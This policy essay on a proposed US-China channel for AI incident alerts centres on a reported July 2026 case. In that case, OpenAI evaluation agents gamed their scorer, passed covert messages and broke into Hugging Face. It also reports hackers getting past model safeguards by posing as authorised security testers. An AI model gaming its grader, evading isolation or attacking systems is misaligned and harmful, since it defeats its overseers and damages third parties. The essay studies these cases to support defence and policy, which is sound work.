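A warning about an AI agent loose in someone's network is useful only if it arrives within hours, whereas testers can exchange forms and statistical methods at any time. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good case for testing possible answers, because OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible.

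### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, with some safeguards turned off to show the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Some agents were stuck on tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

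Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. In its own technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the tests.

The attack began on Saturday 11 July and was winding down the next day. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) worked out who knew what from a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was affected. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and keys that an internal investigation had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the attackers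 were its own agents.

According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, OpenAI missed signs of trouble for weeks before the attack. Tom's Hardware reported that two models from the American company Anthropic refused to analyse Hugging Face's records of the attack because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai.

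### Which events would count?

In September, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In November he spoke of "serious" incidents. Neither description would help a duty officer much in deciding whether to report an incident. The Hugging Face break-in might not have counted as a national security matter because it harmed a private company, but a break-in by the same agents at a Chinese ministry certainly would have.

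The most detailed answer comes from *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines. Elmgren and Koh would reserve the channel for shared dangers, such as escaped agents, stolen models and misuse by criminals, and have governments' clearly hostile acts handled elsewhere.

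This definition is sensible but hard to apply early. On 11 July nobody at Hugging Face or OpenAI knew that 700 agents were involved, so they could not have said whether a large response was needed. A simpler trigger would be any unauthorised entry by one country's AI agents into a computer system in the other. Engineers can often recognise such an entry before they know how much damage it has done. This trigger would cover some trivial cases, which the two governments could handle with a routine message. Elmgren and Koh also want to sort cases into three tiers with different procedures.

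The opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished has a longer list, which includes stolen model weights (the trained parameters), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, deception that gets around safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits and a significant loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in would meet several of these criteria. But "behaviour outside intended limits" could cover daily events in a busy laboratory, and Beijing does not need a report of every one.

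The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, wants the two governments to agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI (*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The phrase comes from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted to separate such threats from technological competition. Borrowing Beijing's words is good diplomacy, but the think tank also wants the same definition to determine when both countries should slow AI development. A government would be reluctant to report a "genuine" threat if doing so might oblige its companies to slow down, so the channel needs its own, lower threshold for reporting.

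### Who would send a warning, and who would answer?

Neither government has named an agency to run the channel. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, which already runs the US nuclear message centre, with technical support from CAISI. In China, they would pair the foreign ministry with CAC, the internet regulator, or put CAC in charge so that warnings reach technical staff sooner. They prefer civilian agencies because Beijing tends to cut military contacts during disputes. CAISI has since lost senior staff and still has no permanent leader, which weakens the American side of the plan.

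They also found that calls on the existing telephone line between the defence ministries require 48 hours' notice. If Hugging Face had been in China and Beijing had requested a call as soon as the attack began, the attack would have been mostly over before the call took place.

Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so two desks staffed only from nine to five local time would never be open at the same time. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people once holidays are included. That is cheap by the standards of either government, though the staff would need to speak the other side's language and know enough about AI to ask useful questions.

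Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, count the absence of companies from the official plans as a weakness. OpenAI and Hugging Face could contact each other themselves, but an American laboratory and a Chinese bank probably could not, or their lawyers would stop them. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add industry representatives to the working groups behind the channel. It makes sense for companies to help write the procedures and supply the facts, but for governments to send the messages, because a company's engineer cannot assure Beijing that the US government had nothing to do with an attack.

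### What would the message contain?

Bessent's word "promptly" is the only public standard for speed, and there is none for content. A useful first notice could be very short:

- when the activity started and whether it is still going on
- which systems it has reached, as far as anyone knows
- how the other side can recognise and block it
- what the sender has done to stop it
- how sure the sender is of each point, and when the next update will come

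The sender can leave out the model's design, its test scores and the attack code. Elmgren and Koh would also leave out intelligence and discussion of who is to blame. They suggest basing a shared template on existing work, such as the common reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

The entry about certainty is needed because early reports usually contain errors. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July described access to limited internal datasets and some credentials. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how the company added findings about customer content on 27 July, later changed the reported duration of the attack, and on 30 July corrected its account of outside organisations' roles. Each version was reasonable when Hugging Face wrote it. If two rival governments had exchanged those versions without saying which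 parts were provisional, the corrections could have looked like attempts to deceive.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The channel therefore needs at least two deadlines, perhaps a few hours for a first notice and a month for a fuller account. Godek and Elmgren make the later review one of four functions of their proposed dialogue, which they model partly on the maritime talks between the US and Chinese militaries.

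GCSP's 72-hour window would fall awkwardly between the two. The agents took control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, so a warning after three days could help with repairs but not defence.

### How would Beijing know that the message was real?

Neither government has publicly discussed how to authenticate warnings. A forged warning could do damage, for instance by persuading a power company to disconnect working equipment. Ordinary email would be a poor choice because the agent that caused the emergency might be reading it. A familiar voice on the telephone is no longer good proof of identity because AI can imitate voices.

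Digital signatures are the usual way to verify who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The sender's computer combines the message with a secret key to produce a short code, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes a word of the message, the check fails. Officials could exchange the public keys in person and keep the equipment separate from their ordinary networks. They could also confirm the most serious messages through a second channel. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has a project called CATALINK to build crisis communications that keep working when other systems fail.

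A signature proves who sent the message. It does not prove that the message is true.

The receiver's duties are just as undefined. Without agreed limits, either government could publish the other's warning, use it to justify sanctions or study it for ways to attack. The two could promise to use a notice only to protect systems and find the cause, to share it only with people who need it for that work, and not to treat it as an admission that the state was responsible. But as Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the September arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, so neither government could hold the other to these promises. A cautious official would write every notice assuming that the other country's spies will read it.

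The proposals address different parts of the problem. The Center for American Progress wants an "AI red phone" for urgent, real-time concerns, but does not say who would staff it or what a message should look like. It would also open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let Chinese officials ask questions, a good way to test whether the two sides can discuss an accident at all. GCSP's article does not propose a bilateral line, but its common list and deadline would help governments learn what has happened inside companies. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) stress that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular contact would probably help more than a better hotline, though not much if the officials had nothing to report.

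### How would the governments find out?

Companies usually know about an AI incident before their governments do. Domestic reporting rules determine how quickly governments find out, and the US and Chinese rules approach incidents from opposite starting points.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier AI developers | The state's emergency services office | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police, if it threatens imminent death or serious injury |
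| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier AI developers | The state | 72 hours after determining that a critical safety incident occurred |
| China's cyber incident measures, in force since November 2025 | Organisations that own or run networks | Regulators, and in some cases the police | One hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most other operators, if the incident is serious enough |

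The American laws require a model's owner to report an incident, while the Chinese measures mostly require the victim to report it. If an American AI agent broke into a large Chinese company, the Chinese government could know by that evening. The US federal government might not know for weeks, and the report would first go to state officials in California or New York. California may forward a report to the federal government but does not have to.

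The clock for the American deadlines also starts late. If OpenAI's had started on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, New York's rule would have required a report by 23 July and California's by 4 August, 12 and 24 days after the attack began. California's law may not have covered the break-in, because most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe, although one part covers models that deceive their developers to escape control.

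China's cyber measures also leave a gap, because they do not clearly require a Chinese laboratory to report that its agent broke into an American company's network if the laboratory's own network was not damaged. Beijing does seem to be taking AI incidents more seriously. Elmgren and Koh note that its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

Before the September talks, American officials suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report that the Center for American Progress quotes. The think tank considers this too weak after July, and it is right about incidents that cross a border. Washington could ask developers to call the channel's desk as soon as they suspect that one of their agents has entered a foreign system, since an early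 call would be more useful than a polished report two weeks later.

### If the victim were Chinese

An AI agent has already strayed into a foreign government's systems. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics during training and evaluation in June 2026, EconoTimes reported. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Because Australia is an American ally, anyone was unlikely to mistake the incident for an act of war.

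In a hypothetical case, AI agents from an American laboratory break into a company in Hangzhou that stores records for Chinese hospitals, without the laboratory's knowledge. The table shows what would happen over the first three days if the channel worked well.

| Time since the break-in | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 hours | The company finds an intruder and tells regulators, who see traffic from American servers | The same |
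| 12–24 hours | Beijing suspects the NSA. Its diplomats demand an explanation while its security services consider retaliating | CAC sends a query with the times and server addresses. The American desk acknowledges it and calls cloud companies and laboratories |
| 24–48 hours | American officials find no government operation and deny responsibility. Beijing does not believe them | A cloud company identifies its customer. The laboratory stops the agents, and Washington reports that a failed test was the probable cause |
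| 48–72 hours | Beijing accuses Washington in public. The laboratory reads the news and starts checking its records | Washington sends a fuller notice about what the agents reached and which passwords to change |

In this story, the victim sends the first message, a question. The channel should carry such questions, though Bessent's November description might not cover them. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI understood it, and a Chinese company might also be the first to detect an attack.

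The right-hand column is optimistic. OpenAI took four days to make the connection after Hugging Face publicly announced an attack by AI agents. Precise times and addresses would be easier to match than a public announcement, but they might first lead to an innocent company whose account the agents had used. After 72 hours, the American desk might still know nothing. It could at least keep reporting what it had checked and when it would write again, which would give Beijing a reason to wait. But Beijing would know that a government covering up its own operation would send much the same message.

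### Why stay silent?

A government that sends a warning admits a failure and hints at what its companies' models can do. The company may have more to fear from the courts, because a notice to China could become evidence in a lawsuit against it. State attorneys general opened investigations of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and California sued the company in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

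Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents, and that this worry influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

A simple rule describes the choice. Notifying pays when the chance of being misread, multiplied by the cost of the other side's response, is greater than the cost of disclosure:

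p × R > D

Suppose officials in Washington learn that an American AI agent is inside a Chinese network. They think there is a 10 per cent chance that Beijing will take it for an attack, and that retaliation would cost $5 billion. The expected cost of staying silent is then $500 million. If disclosure would cost $200 million in lawsuits, lost business and exposed secrets, they should notify Beijing. On this narrow calculation, they should stay silent if the chance that Beijing will mistake the intrusion for an attack is below 4 per cent ($200 million ÷ $5 billion).

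A notice may not remove all the risk. If Beijing would still misread the event 3% of the time after receiving one, the notice cuts the chance by seven percentage points and is worth $350 million, which is still enough to justify sending it in this case. But an accident that never leaves the laboratory has close to zero chance of being misread, so a government following the rule would not report it. Governments are therefore likely to use the channel to report accidents that cross the border, and much less likely to report near misses that the other country could learn from.

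The company might bear $150 million of the disclosure cost but only 5 per cent of the expected cost of retaliation, or $25 million. It would therefore keep quiet, even though the country as a whole would gain from a warning. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which would hardly change the company's decision. Congress could do more by barring the use of a prompt notice as evidence in court, while still letting people sue over the accident itself.

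China might also ask for something in return for taking part, as Elmgren and Koh say it has done with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection against this is for both countries to feel about equally exposed, and they see signs that both do in the alarm over Mythos in Washington and among Chinese experts. Under the rule, the channel works best when p × R is large for both countries.

### False alarms, lies and an unused line

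Serious incidents are rare, so even a good detection system will produce many false alarms. Suppose a desk examines 1,000 suspicious events in a year, of which ten are real. If it catches nine of those and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest, it will send about 19 warnings, ten of them false. Officials who expect every warning to be right would soon stop reading them. They would do better to expect about half to be false, and to make withdrawing a warning easy and painless.

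Deliberate deception is harder to deal with. A government could attack a network and then use the channel to blame a runaway agent. It could also send a false warning to see which systems the other side rushes to protect. The receiver should therefore check what it can against its own records, and sending a notice should not excuse the sender from further questions. A false report also gives the other side times and technical details to compare with the evidence, a risk the sender could avoid by staying silent. That risk may deter casual lies, but it would not stop a government that had prepared false evidence in advance.

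The channel seems most likely to fail through neglect. Washington and Beijing have had working lines before, but some calls went unanswered. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks the two countries could easily set up the new mechanism but questions whether they will use it effectively. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He argues that the governments need only acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, without first trusting each other, and that agreeing on contacts and incident categories would help clarify intentions early in a crisis.

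Sun's argument is a good reason to open the line, but staff at the two desks will forget how to use it if they wait for a disaster. Elmgren and Koh would also use it for regular exchanges outside emergencies. The two desks could send a test message every day, rehearse a fictional incident every few months and share public reports of accidents in between. If one side stopped answering the daily test, the other would at least find out before it had something urgent to send.

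## Could they handle cyber incidents together?

An incident channel would connect two governments that each accuse the other of breaking into its most important networks. They could still work together on some incidents, depending mostly on who they think is responsible.

### What each government accuses the other of

The most serious US accusation concerns the Chinese group Volt Typhoon. CISA (2024), the US agency that defends civilian networks, and its partners assessed that the group was entering infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt them in a major crisis or conflict. The hackers mostly use tools already on the machines they enter, which leaves little for defenders to notice. They kept access to some targets for five years, according to TechTarget's *CISA*.

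Salt Typhoon, another group that Washington links to Beijing, does more traditional spying. It broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and took records of who had called whom. HSToday's *Joint Advisory Details Chinese State-Sponsored Hacking of Critical Infrastructure* summarises a warning by American and allied agencies about a wider campaign to gain long-term access to networks around the world. On 8 October 2026 the NSA joined the FBI in a warning about Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company that they say has helped government-linked hackers break into organisations in healthcare, manufacturing and other sectors.

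When China accuses the US of hacking, it usually blames the NSA. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they called NSA agents and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had hacked the centre that keeps China's official time, which banks, power grids and the armed forces rely on. The American embassy did not answer the accusation directly but called China the most active threat to American networks.

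In July 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China had always cracked down on hacking, and he accused the United States of systematic cyberattacks against the world (Global Times' *China opposes spreading false cybersecurity information for political purposes* (2026)). In November, his colleague Mao Ning rejected a British warning about Chinese hackers' use of AI and called for new rules under the United Nations (Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026)).

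American accusations are usually easier to check, because US advisories list technical traces that defenders elsewhere can look for, while Chinese reports have often given less detail. But Edward Snowden's leaks leave little doubt that the NSA hacks Chinese targets, so Beijing's general complaint is credible even where a particular case is unproven.

Officials may be franker in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that at a Geneva meeting the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the infrastructure break-ins to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took these indirect remarks as an admission and a warning. If they were right, Volt Typhoon is partly meant to deter the United States, and Beijing won't give it up in exchange for better information sharing.

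China called for talks the day after the October advisory, when Mao urged Washington to drop its double standards and address cyber risks jointly through equal dialogue, according to CRI's *Chinesisches Außenministerium* (2026). "Equal" probably means the talks should not begin with a list of American accusations.

### Do hackers use Chinese models?

In the best-known early case, the American company Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The hackers pretended to be doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published technical details they could check.

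A year later Bessent said, correctly, that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne). The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, according to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). DeepSeek's models were popular, though researchers could not always tell which model a group had used. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes another Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia.

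Chinese models have also become better at hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee cite an American developer's September finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. They add that someone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees' chairmen want to reduce American use of Chinese models, so they have reason to stress the danger, but they are right about the safeguards.

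Bessent left out American tools, which often turn up in the same attacks. In June 2026, the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held records of a spying campaign against governments and financial companies. The hackers had used both DeepSeek and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026).

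The same mixture appeared in the autumn, when someone broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) calls these the first known attacks by AI agents on the financial sector. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's findings that the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool for testing network security, with models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and the American company xAI. The models ran inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which can run other companies' models, so Anthropic's own models may not have been used.

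### Who is behind an agent?

AI agents weaken some of the clues that FireEye used to attribute attacks, because an agent can work all night and write code in any language. Two unrelated gangs that use the same model may also leave similar traces, so their attacks could look like one campaign.

The evidence may be scattered across several countries too. In the South Korean attacks, it was divided roughly as follows:

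| Party | Where it is | What it might know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Unknown; CrowdStrike suspects a Chinese speaker who wanted money | Who ordered the attack, and why |
| Maker of the hacking tool | China | Perhaps nothing, if the tool ran on the attacker's machine |
| Model developers | China and the United States | Prompts and account details, if the attacker used their servers |
| Server companies | Behind the 33 internet addresses that investigators found | Who rented the servers, and how they paid |
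| Victims | South Korea | What the agents did inside the networks |

The use of a Chinese tool and two Chinese models does not show that the attacker was in China, and the fact that an attacker speaks Chinese is weak evidence of a government operation. Similarly, the use of Claude Code in an attack would not implicate the US government.

Kang Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace because the companies behind it do not report criminal misuse. This is a fair criticism of companies that run models for customers on their own servers. But if a hacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the developer cannot see the misuse, whether or not it is Chinese. Lee describes an attack in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems in four days and compromised at least 85 accounts. The Israeli company that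 investigated could not determine which model the agents used.

American and Chinese investigators would often need records from each other's companies quickly, because companies delete old logs. The two countries have had an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases since 2001, but requests under it can take months. A faster first step would be a request to preserve records. American police could give Beijing a server address and a time, and ask that the Chinese company not delete anything while lawyers argued about who could read it. The request would reveal little about how the Americans had found the server.

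### Criminals first

Crimes by gangs that work for neither government are the easiest cases for cooperation. In Shenzhen, Xi said joint work against telecommunications and online fraud "has yielded positive results", Xinhua reported. He gave no figures, and the two governments have been more specific about their joint drug cases.

One of the largest recent fraud cases is less encouraging. Both governments wanted to stop the fraud, but they pursued the suspect and the money separately. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born head of a Cambodian business group, over compounds where captive workers ran online scams, and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. The following month China's national computer virus centre accused the US government of stealing the bitcoin by hacking. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China.

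Kyle Chan's proposal for sharing information about AI misuse covers only non-state actors and is designed for cases like these. He expects even narrow sharing to help agencies and companies recognise recurring tactics and improve detection (Hass and Chan). For example, the agents in Taiwan got past their model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised security test. If a Chinese developer noticed many new accounts making that claim and then scanning banks, it could describe the pattern to American developers without naming any customers, and they could search for it among their own users. Chan also proposes using an emergency line during a live attack to clarify who was responsible and, where interests overlap, to coordinate the response.

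Attackers could use a shared example of a prompt that defeated a model's safeguards, so developers should describe such prompts rather than copy them out. If Anthropic shared a list of the behaviours it can detect, Chinese intelligence would learn which ones to avoid. Developers could limit the damage by sharing a pattern of behaviour only after they had blocked it.

It is also unclear who counts as a non-state actor. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to Chinese hacking contractors. They worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army, according to Lee. Beijing would be unlikely to report such people as criminals. The two governments should therefore start with fraud and extortion cases, where the demand for money gives some indication of motive, and share facts such as server addresses and payment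 accounts.

### Accidents and government operations

An accident is harder to handle together than a crime because the victim has to believe the explanation. Suppose American officials find a Chinese AI agent inside a power company and, with Volt Typhoon in mind, put the chance of an accident at 10 per cent. Beijing then says it was an accident. If the officials think Beijing would say this after 90 per cent of real accidents and 60 per cent of deliberate operations, the statement should raise their estimate only to about 14 per cent.

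Officials would need better evidence, of a kind that is hard for a liar to produce. A log of the agent's commands is not enough, since a deliberate attacker would have one too. Records made before the break-in, such as the task the laboratory had set and other runs of the same test, would be more useful. If honest laboratories could supply convincing records 80 per cent of the time and liars only 10 per cent, such records would raise the officials' estimate of the chance that the laboratory is telling the truth from 14 to about 57 per cent.

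Laboratories could make their test records more convincing by giving a neutral body a digital fingerprint of them each day, without the records themselves. After an accident, the fingerprint would show that nobody had written or changed the records since the fingerprint was taken. A government could still disguise an operation as a test, but it would have to plan the disguise from the start.

Chinese officials would have similar doubts about an American explanation, partly because the NSA works closely with American developers. An outside investigation like METR's at OpenAI might reassure them somewhat, though they would probably want to choose one of the investigators.

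Even when a government has ordered an attack, the other government can complain privately, ask for the intruders to leave and say which kinds of intrusion it would treat as an attack. The Geneva meeting of December 2024 suggests that officials can have this conversation, but there is no public evidence that the meeting changed what Chinese hackers did.

### Who hears about a software flaw first?

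The two governments can help each other without discussing an attack by reporting flaws in software that both countries use. If American officials tell the maintainers of Linux about a flaw, the fix protects hospitals in both countries. If they keep it secret, those hospitals stay exposed, but the NSA can use the flaw to spy.

China's intelligence services may learn of a software flaw before anyone can fix it. Since September 2021, companies that provide network products in China have had to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours, often before a patch exists. The ministry passes reports to other agencies, and researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations.

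A 2021 case shows how this discourages help across borders. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that a vast number of computers use to log their activity, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The foundation's fix protected users everywhere. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

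The US government decides case by case whether to reveal software flaws its agencies know about. Under rules the White House published in 2017, officials from several departments weigh a flaw's value for spying against the danger of leaving it unfixed. The government said it had disclosed 39 flaws through this process in 2023, but did not say how many it had kept secret. The NSA used one Windows flaw for years before somebody stole the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in 2017. North Korean hackers then built the tool into WannaCry, a program that locked computers in British hospitals and Chinese universities.

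Each side has good reason to suspect the other of stockpiling software flaws. The Chinese rule reaches further because it requires companies to report the flaws they find to the government, whereas an American company can usually go straight to the software's maker. But the US keeps secret how many flaws it holds, so Beijing has no reason to assume the number is small.

AI may make stockpiles of secret software flaws less valuable. RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover and publish about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile each year. At that rate, a flaw has about an 84 per cent chance of staying secret for three years. If AI tools raised the yearly rate to 50 per cent, the chance would fall to 12.5 per cent. Governments would then have less to lose by reporting flaws early, though some might hurry to use them before others published them.

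The two governments could therefore promise to tell the maintainers of open-source software about flaws their AI models find in it. Neither would have to send the other anything, because both would receive the patch. Outsiders could count the flaws each country reported but not the ones it kept secret, so they could only partly verify that the promise was being kept. China would also have to assure its companies that they would not be punished for telling a foreign maintainer about a flaw immediately.

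### A weakness in encryption

In December 2026 Washington had to decide how much to reveal about weaknesses that may affect both countries. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding their methods. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a patch cannot remove them. Users have to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers.

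The NSA and two other US agencies had already issued a public warning on 2 December, which said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected methods. They also have not said whether the discovery breaks these methods or only weakens the assumptions behind them (Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common ways to set up a secure connection (Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

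China is probably exposed too. It uses the same internet standards for much of its foreign traffic, and its national standard, SM2, is a form of elliptic-curve cryptography. A bank in Shanghai can read and follow the American advice, but the United States has not told China what the flaw is.

That may be as much as either government would tell the other. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and it could use a weakness in China's encryption to read messages it has already recorded. A detailed warning would also teach Chinese researchers how to attack American systems still awaiting replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and slower organisations will take longer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies think they could plausibly break encryption with enough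 computing power, and that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause it.

Even a vague warning reveals to researchers that there is a weakness to look for, and it leaves defenders guessing about the details. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the public has to rely on scraps of evidence because the experts who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. Such secrecy would bother Chinese defenders even more than American ones, because many of them would suspect the NSA of steering them towards methods it can break.

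A weakness is much easier to disclose when nobody depends on the affected method. In July 2026 Anthropic published improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

If a Chinese laboratory found the next weakness first, it would probably face pressure to tell only the Chinese government, which might not issue even a vague warning. The two governments could agree that whichever learns of such a weakness will publicly recommend a replacement while keeping the attack secret. Neither could prove that the other had withheld a warning, but each would have some reason to comply, because its own banks would need the same advice.

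### Hospitals, banks and nuclear command

Some proposals would put certain targets off limits. Under existing UN norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure, but that category is so broad that governments can argue about almost any case. A shorter list of targets might be clearer. In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested that the United States, Russia and China agree to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems. In 2017 researchers at the Carnegie Endowment proposed a ban on manipulating financial data. The International Committee of the Red Cross is working on a digital emblem to mark the computers of hospitals and aid organisations.

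In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

| Target | What a promise could forbid | Why a government might break it | Would the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Disrupting care or changing records | To hurt an enemy's population in a war | Usually |
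| Banks and payment systems | Changing or destroying records | To put pressure on an enemy's economy | Usually, once accounts stop matching |
| Nuclear command | Any entry at all | To learn about an enemy's launch, or prevent it | Perhaps not for years |

A promise not to disrupt hospitals seems the most feasible, because disrupting them brings little military advantage and a great deal of blame. The promise would have to allow spying, since both governments would want to keep stealing data. But an intruder who is copying patients' records could usually also lock them, and the hospital cannot tell which the intruder intends.

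The US and Chinese economies are so interdependent that corrupting a large bank's records would hurt both. In peacetime, this gives each government a good reason to keep a promise not to attack banks. A war over Taiwan would weaken that reason, because the United States would probably use financial sanctions and China might want to retaliate against the financial system.

Nuclear command is the most important of these targets and the hardest to protect by agreement. During a crisis, a government could conclude merely from finding an intruder there that the other was about to attack its nuclear weapons. But some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a promise to leave them alone would also protect systems that each military would want to attack in a conventional war. Neither side could check the other's compliance without revealing how its own systems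 work.

None of these lists would stop Volt Typhoon's reported break-ins at power and water companies. Washington would value a Chinese promise to stay out of those companies' systems more than one about hospitals, which also makes Beijing less likely to offer it.

The United States and China can each restrain their own AI agents without an agreement. Each could give its agents a list of hospital networks they may not contact, and block those connections with controls outside the model that the agents cannot change. The list would never be complete, because many hospitals keep their records on cloud servers shared with other businesses.

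## Does rivalry make cooperation unwise or unworkable?

Members of Congress have pressed the Trump administration to take different approaches to Chinese AI. Days before Xi's September visit, 29 House members asked for shared safety standards, a crisis channel and talks between researchers, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues wanted a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, the Republican committee chairmen John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino released a document in whose title, as given in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report*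 (2026), they accuse China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

Moolenaar and Garbarino were criticising American companies, not diplomats, but the case against talking to China draws on the same distrust. Sceptics think talks would leak technology, and that China would use them to hold the United States back, make promises nobody could check, and treat the talks as a favour it could withdraw.

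### Who would learn more from talking?

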